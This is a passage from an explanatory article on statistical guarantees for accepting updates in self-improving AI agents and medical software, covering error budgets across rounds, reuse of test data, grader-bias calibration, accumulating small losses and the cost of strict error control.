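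HELM Lite needed about twice as large a share because its candidates were chosen to be close to the parent. The 0.5% is 2 wrong verdicts in 384 runs. The fixed order gave wrong verdicts in 5 of the 24 rounds (20.8%), although it seems efficient. Those models had not been tuned on the items, so an unshuffled order can mislead an evaluator even without adaptive choice.

Wang and colleagues replayed the loops with deliberately poor predictions as well, using 64 orders per round:

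| Predicted differences | Scores read |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4% |
| From earlier rounds | 19.6% |
| From earlier rounds, shuffled among tasks | 23.7% |
| True differences with the sign reversed | 24.7% |
| True differences | 12.8% |

None of these 15,360 runs gave a wrong verdict. But most recorded candidates were far enough from the requirements to make mistakes unlikely, so the runs are weak evidence of the error rate in close cases. A harder test used tables edited so that candidates just met or just missed the requirements. With predictions from earlier rounds, the method wrongly accepted a candidate in 0.14% of runs and wrongly reported "none better" in 0.97%. The permitted rate was 2.5% for each.

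Simpler rules made many more mistakes. One rule, adapted from the prompt optimiser GEPA, accepts the first candidate that beats the parent on three random mathematics tasks without doing worse on a small control sample. It accepted a candidate that didn't qualify in 57.8% of replays. Another rule used as many scores as BranchCert but accepted the candidate with the best estimate that met the requirements. It accepted a candidate that didn't qualify in 16.9% of replays.

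Wang and colleagues also ran new loops with equal budgets. BranchCert completed 12 rounds, compared with 4 for full scoring, and its final prompts scored an average of 5.9 points higher on separate mathematics tasks. This is weak evidence of a better final result, because there were only three pairs of loops, with differences of 0.2, 7.8 and 9.8 points.

### The check on fresh tasks

BranchCert's theorem doesn't address whether an accepted prompt will help on other tasks, so Wang and colleagues compared the first and last prompt of each recorded loop on 500 new mathematics problems and 500 new general-knowledge questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.9 points on the mathematics problems, with a standard error of 1.9 across the six loops, and by 0.4 points on the general-knowledge questions.

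Accuracy in mathematics improved in all five loops that had accepted an edit, but one loop gained 13.8 points, and without it the average gain falls to 3.1 points. With only six loops, a 95% interval for the average gain runs from about 0 to 10 points. The loops accepted only seven edits, and none accepted more than two, so they had little chance to accumulate edits that helped only on the original tasks. Longer loops would test for this better.

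### Choosing the target

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 items. Only model A is right on 35 items, only model B is right on 25, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. A is 1 point ahead on this test set, with no sampling uncertainty. For new items, the paired interval for A's lead is 1.0 ± 1.5 points, so B could be better. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

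If the aim is to rank models on a published benchmark, the full-test-set score is the right target. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives this example and two others: comparing two models on the same problems and auditing a fixed collection of items. A company that requires every update to pass the same fixed set of checks is in a similar position. In these cases, reading the items in random order can save a lot of computation, and earlier tuning on the items doesn't invalidate the intervals.

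Repeated runs complicate this slightly, because the evaluator may want the average score over all possible runs on the same questions. Extra runs make the estimate of that average more precise, but they can't show how the score would vary on new questions. In Ye's simulations with 1,000 problems and 512 runs of each, the interval for one measure of problem-solving ability was typically 3.2 points wide for the fixed benchmark. The interval for the population of problems would have been 5.7 points wide even if the evaluator knew the model's exact chance of solving each problem.

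Someone choosing a model to deploy needs to know its population accuracy, because users will bring new cases. The test items should resemble those cases, and developers should not have used the items to tune the model. In a self-improvement loop, developers can use BranchCert to decide efficiently which edits to keep, then evaluate the final program once on unused items to estimate its accuracy in use.

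## When correct coverage can be assumed in every round

Proofs about development loops, which may run for dozens of rounds, often include the step "suppose all intervals are correct in all rounds". Maron and Moore's proof for their racing algorithm uses it. The rest is ordinary logic. Suppose a candidate replaces the current model only when the interval for its lead in accuracy lies entirely above zero. If every interval contains the true lead, then every replacement is a real improvement and accuracy never falls.

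An argument can assume correct coverage in every round if someone has shown that all the intervals contain the true accuracies at once with probability at least 1 − α. Its conclusion then holds with at least that probability. Coverage of 95% in each round doesn't guarantee 95% coverage across all rounds. If every round uses fresh test items, each interval has a 5% chance of missing, independent of earlier rounds, so the probability that all the intervals are correct over 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. On average, 2.5 of the 50 intervals are wrong.

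### Dividing the error level among rounds

If a loop will run for exactly 50 rounds, each round can have an error level of 0.05/50, or 0.001. If nobody knows how long the loop will run, the levels have to shrink from round to round, as they do for an unlimited number of looks. One choice for round t is

α_t = α/(t(t + 1)).

Since 1/(t(t + 1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the levels of the first T rounds add up to α(1 − 1/(T + 1)). The sum approaches α but never exceeds it.

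The error levels α_t can be added up even though each candidate depends on earlier results. The history of the first t − 1 rounds determines the current model and the candidate before the items for round t are drawn. Whatever that history is, the bound for round t fails with probability at most α_t, so the same limit holds on average over all histories. Wu, Yin and colleagues give this proof in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) and note that the rounds need not be independent. The title refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Their method uses a statistical test instead of such a proof, and the test gets a share of a total error level.

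Only a lower bound on the candidate's lead matters for accepting it. Paired differences range from −1 to +1, so Hoeffding's one-sided bound lies √(2 ln(1/α_t)/n) below the observed lead. For α = 0.05:

| Round | Error level | Margin with 2,000 fresh items | Items for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 6.1 points | 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 8.8 points | 6,200 |
| 50 | 0.00002 | 10.4 points | 8,700 |
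| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 13.0 points | 13,400 |

With 2,000 test items, a candidate in round 50 must score at least 10.4 percentage points higher than the current model. The required margin would be 5.5 points in every round without correction, and 8.3 points if the allowed error probability were divided equally among exactly 50 rounds.

Much of this margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the possibility that the two models disagree on every item. If they disagree on only 200 of the 2,000 items, an exact binomial test requires the candidate to lead by 30 items in round 1 (1.5 percentage points) and by 60 in round 50 (3 points). Switching to the exact test therefore reduces the margin more than dropping the correction would.

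Wu and colleagues used the exact test in a short demonstration on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Each attempt drew 25,000 images at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool. On the first attempt, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the current model on 954, so the candidate replaced it. The next candidate, trained from the new model, was 0.4 points ahead on the development data. On the fresh draws, only this candidate was right on 401 and only the new model on 405, so the candidate failed the test. Two attempts show that the procedure can be carried out but are too few to estimate its long-run error rate.

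The round number has to include failed attempts as well as accepted updates. If a team counted only accepted updates, the level would stay at 0.025 until the first acceptance. With 50 useless candidates in a row, the chance of accepting at least one could then reach 72%.

### Fresh items or corrected reuse

The proof requires each candidate to be final before anyone draws the items used to test it. Dividing the error level does not make up for breaking this condition. Suppose a developer sees exact scores on the same 2,000 two-choice items in every round, submits 49 random guessers, and in round 50 submits a majority vote built from their scores. The one-sided bound on a single model's accuracy in that round is 5.2 points below the score. The vote scores about 55% on average, so the bound is wrongly above 50% in about two runs out of five. The error level for that round allows such an error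 in only one run in 51,000.

Reuse is safe if the correction covers every model that the feedback could have led to. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, build this into a system for continuous integration, the practice of automatically testing every change to a piece of software. Developers learn only whether each model passed, so for H models the system divides the permitted failure probability by 2^H, the number of possible histories. Suppose 32 successive models each have to meet an accuracy requirement, with a margin of one point and a total failure probability of 0.0001. The number of labelled items needed is about:

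- 63,000 if the developers learn nothing until the end
- 157,000 if they learn after each model whether it passed
- 2 million if every model gets its own test set

The system alerts the team when a test set has been used for its planned number of models, and the developers can then use the old items themselves. In another mode, the team replaces the test set as soon as one model passes. Until then every model has failed, so only one history of results is possible and 63,000 items per test set are enough. The permitted failure probability applies to each test set separately. For a guarantee that covers the whole life of a product, the team would also have to divide that probability among all the test sets.

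Comparing each model with the previous one takes more test items, but Renggli and colleagues reduce the number needed when the two models rarely disagree. If successive models differ on at most 10% of items, 67,000 items are enough for 32 comparisons with pass-or-fail feedback, compared with 642,000 by their basic method. Also, only the items on which the two models' answers differ need labels.

Medical test data are expensive, and regulators have a direct interest in reusing them. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), who include staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also release only pass or fail in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. They point out that dividing the error level equally among all pass-fail histories wastes most of it on unlikely ones. A developer who expects most updates to pass can assign more of it to histories with mostly passes.

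They also recycle the error level of each approved update by passing it on to later tests. This is safe for the same reason that Holm's procedure is. If the approval was correct, it used up none of the permitted error. If it was false, the guarantee of no false approvals has already failed, and later false approvals cannot make that failure worse. The error level therefore hardly shrinks when most updates are real improvements, but there is little to recycle when most are useless.

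### Looks, groups of items and changing populations

Each bound must also account for how the evaluator looks at the results within a round. Ten uncorrected looks at the 2.5% level in round 1 would give a useless candidate a nearly 10% chance of passing, about twice the error level meant for all rounds together. Planned looks must keep their total error within α_t. With a confidence sequence based on betting, the wealth must reach 1/α_t, which is 40 in round 1 and 51,000 in round 50. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines such tests with a fixed error budget for an agent (a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks) that modifies parts of itself.

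Ignoring groups of related test items raises the error rate by a larger factor in later rounds. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives shared documents, writers and annotation batches as examples of what makes items dependent. Suppose an analyst ignores these groups and the true standard error is twice the calculated one. The test for round 50 requires a lead of 4.1 calculated standard errors, which is about 2.06 true ones. A useless candidate then passes with a probability of 2% instead of the permitted 0.002%, a thousandfold increase. In round 1, the probability rises from 2.5% to 16%, about sixfold. Over 50 useless candidates, the evaluator would accept about two on average, while the error budget allows an average of at most 0.05.

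The items in every round must also come from the same population. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, considers this unlikely over long periods in medicine, because patients and clinical practice change. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated classifiers whose performance rose and fell over time. Each proposed update was worse than the current model on average but better at certain moments, and some were still approved under a policy with error control. At the end of the run, the approved model detected 63% of the patients with the disease, while the original would have detected 77%. Averaged over the whole run, the difference was much smaller (69% compared with 71%).

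Testing on the latest data does not solve this problem if the ranking of the models keeps changing, because a correct interval for last month's patients may be wrong for next month's. Feng's alternative lets the software decline to make a prediction and counts each abstention as a fixed loss. It limits the average loss over time if the population changes only gradually, but it does not guarantee that each update is an improvement.

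### Which quantity the intervals cover

A series of correct intervals is useful only for the quantity the intervals describe. Wu and colleagues distinguish between adopting a trained model and adopting the procedure that trained it. A test on fresh items can show that one trained model is better than another, but showing that a new learning rate would do better again with different random starting values requires repeated training runs. A team that tests one lucky run and then adopts its settings for all future training has tested only the model, when it needed to test the procedure.

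In their ImageNet demonstration, the random draws came from a fixed pool of 49,968 images, so the guarantee covers accuracy on that pool. The same images could appear in both attempts without invalidating the guarantee, like the tasks that Wang and colleagues reuse in BranchCert. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a stricter requirement, that each accepted update raise the expected reward on users' tasks. If the validation tasks differ from users' tasks, the intervals can all be correct while the updates make the product worse.

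### A grader that favours the candidate

Many tasks have no answer key, so a program or another language model grades the answers. If the grader scores the candidate too high, the measured lead is too large, and adding test items only narrows the interval around the wrong value. An update can cause this without any deception, for example by changing the agent's writing style to one the grader scores higher.

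Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, includes the grader in a framework for agents that change their own prompts, memory or tools. For each proposed update, the evaluator does the following:

1. Freeze the candidate, then draw a fresh audit sample on which to compare it with the existing versions.
2. Draw a separate calibration sample and have both the usual grader and a trusted reference procedure, such as a panel of people, score it.
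3. Calculate a lower bound on the candidate's measured lead, and subtract an upper bound on how much the grader favours the candidate.
4. Accept the candidate only if the result shows a large enough gain on a main objective and no more than a tolerated loss on each protected ability.
5. Check fixed rules, such as limits on which tools the agent may use, then try the candidate on a small scale before adopting it.

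Half of the total error level α goes to the audit bounds and half to the calibration bounds. Within each half, attempt j gets a share proportional to 1/j², so all the adjusted bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − α for any number of attempts.

The evidence comes from 3,000 simulated campaigns without real agents. Each campaign tested ten candidates, and each candidate had an even chance of being 25 points better or 10 points worse than the current version. The grader added 25 points to every candidate's lead, and the required gain was 5 points. Without calibration, 2,997 campaigns accepted at least one harmful candidate. About one campaign in 1,000 has no harmful candidates, so this is practically every campaign in which the error was possible. Raising the sample from 5,000 to 80,000 items made no difference. With calibration, no campaign accepted a harmful candidate.

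In another simulation, the grader favoured the candidate by 5 points on the calibration sample but by 25 on the audit sample, and all 3,000 campaigns accepted a harmful candidate. The calibration items therefore have to come from the same population as the audit items, and the reference procedure has to measure what the evaluator cares about.

Calibration also requires many items. The difference between two graders' verdicts on a pair of answers can range from −2 to +2, twice the range of a paired difference, so achieving the same margin takes four times as many items. Lonkar calculates that with three measures, about 85,000 items per measure are enough at the first attempt, and 232,000 at the hundredth, to reliably recognise a candidate that exceeds the requirement by 10 points. Four fifths of these items are for calibration. A method that accounts for the actual variance would need far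 fewer items for a grader that usually agrees with the reference procedure.

### Small losses that add up

Even if every interval is correct in every round, a product can get steadily worse when the acceptance rule tolerates small losses. Suppose the rule accepts updates that are up to 1 point less accurate than the previous version, perhaps because they are cheaper to run. After 20 updates, accuracy may have fallen by 20 points without any false acceptance. Statisticians call this *bio-creep* in drug trials, where each new drug only has to be not much worse than the previous one.

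Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated repeated updates to medical software, using two measures, sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it correctly identifies as healthy). An update could lose up to 5 points on one measure if it improved the other. Each proposed model stayed within this rule, losing 2.5 points on one measure and gaining 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated between proposals. When the policy compared each proposal only with the last approved model, it approved about nine updates, and both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. Policies that compared each proposal with every earlier approved model approved about one update on average and ended at 78%.

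Lonkar's framework compares the candidate with the current version on the main objectives, but with a fixed reference version on the protected abilities. If the bounds hold and the tolerance is 2 points, no accepted version can be more than 2 points below the reference, however many updates came before it. If the reference becomes outdated, replacing it requires a separate test against the old reference, with its own tolerance and its own share of the error level. The tolerances add up, so after three replacements with a tolerance of 1 point each, an accepted version can be at most 5 points below the original reference, 3 from the replacements and 2 from the original tolerance. This sum is valid only if the measure and the population stay the same.

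### The price of a strict budget

Some developers of self-improving agents argue that a limit on errors over a whole run blocks too many real improvements. *PACE* (2026) tests every update at the same error level and sets no such limit. In its experiments, a correction across rounds was so strict that it sometimes missed the real improvement. *PACE* also reports that reusing the same items did not make errors accumulate under its test, but this finding is about the developers in those experiments and is not a general guarantee.

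Wu and colleagues' own simulations support the objection. They compared a run-wide budget with a 5% test in every round, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in each setting. The budget reduced the share of runs with any false acceptance from between 3% and 4% to at most 0.2%. But almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of updates with no effect, which don't harm performance. When the real improvements were small, the budget let through an average of 0.32 of them per run, compared with 1.30 for the 5% tests. When some were large, the averages were 5.0 with the budget and 5.4 with the 5% tests.

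The test was also weak. With at most 512 observations, it had a 28.7% chance of detecting a gain of 0.10 at the 5% level and a 4.6% chance at the level used for the tenth attempt. The best possible test would have reached 73% and 15%. A better test would have recovered much of the lost power, but no test could have made up for the small error level at this sample size. Wu and colleagues prove that a loop whose error levels have a finite sum eventually stops accepting updates if the number of yes-or-no observations per round never grows.

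In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) found similar effects in a simulated robot pushing task. With 2,000 trials per stage, a test based only on the range of the scores accepted no updates, while a paired test accepted 31.6%. Mixing earlier tasks into training and accepting every update still led to better learning than using either test.

Accepting updates too easily can also do harm. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested agents on two reading benchmarks and a programming benchmark. When the agents kept every update with a higher validation score, 45.6% of the accepted updates were worse than the versions they replaced. In *EvoMoSkill* (2026), which evolves sets of skills for agents, removing the check that limits regressions lowered the final scores in all nine settings, by 6.4 points on average. The harm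 is sometimes small. In a numerical task from Wu and colleagues, a rule that accepted any candidate with a lead on eight trials accepted a harmful update in 76.5% of runs, but its final success rate was only about 2 points below that of the strict budget, which used nine times as many trials.

Gao and colleagues' method, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad updates among the accepted ones, just as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Each acceptance raises the error level available for later tests, so a successful loop doesn't use it up. The share of inferior updates fell to 2.8%, and final scores were higher on average than with the stricter methods Gao and colleagues tried. But TRUST draws its validation items from the same pool in every round and corrects for this with an allowance that the user sets, which must be large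 enough for the guarantee to hold. *BRIDGE* (2026), a method for approving updates to classifiers, also uses the share of false improvements over many decisions as its standard.

These results strongly support testing updates, but they give less support for limiting the chance of any error at all during ordinary development. A useless change does little harm, and a later round can replace a harmful one. The strict limit is justified when a single bad update could injure someone or can't be undone. A team also needs it before claiming that every update it accepted was an improvement, because a limit on the share of bad updates still allows some.

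For medical software, Feng, Emerson and Simon propose approval policies that limit errors only within a moving window of time, so that the error level used on old tests becomes available again. This avoids "alpha-death", in which the remaining error level is too small for any update to pass, but the policies no longer guarantee a limit on errors over the software's whole life. They suggest that human experts could fully review the software every couple of years, with the automatic policy approving updates in between.
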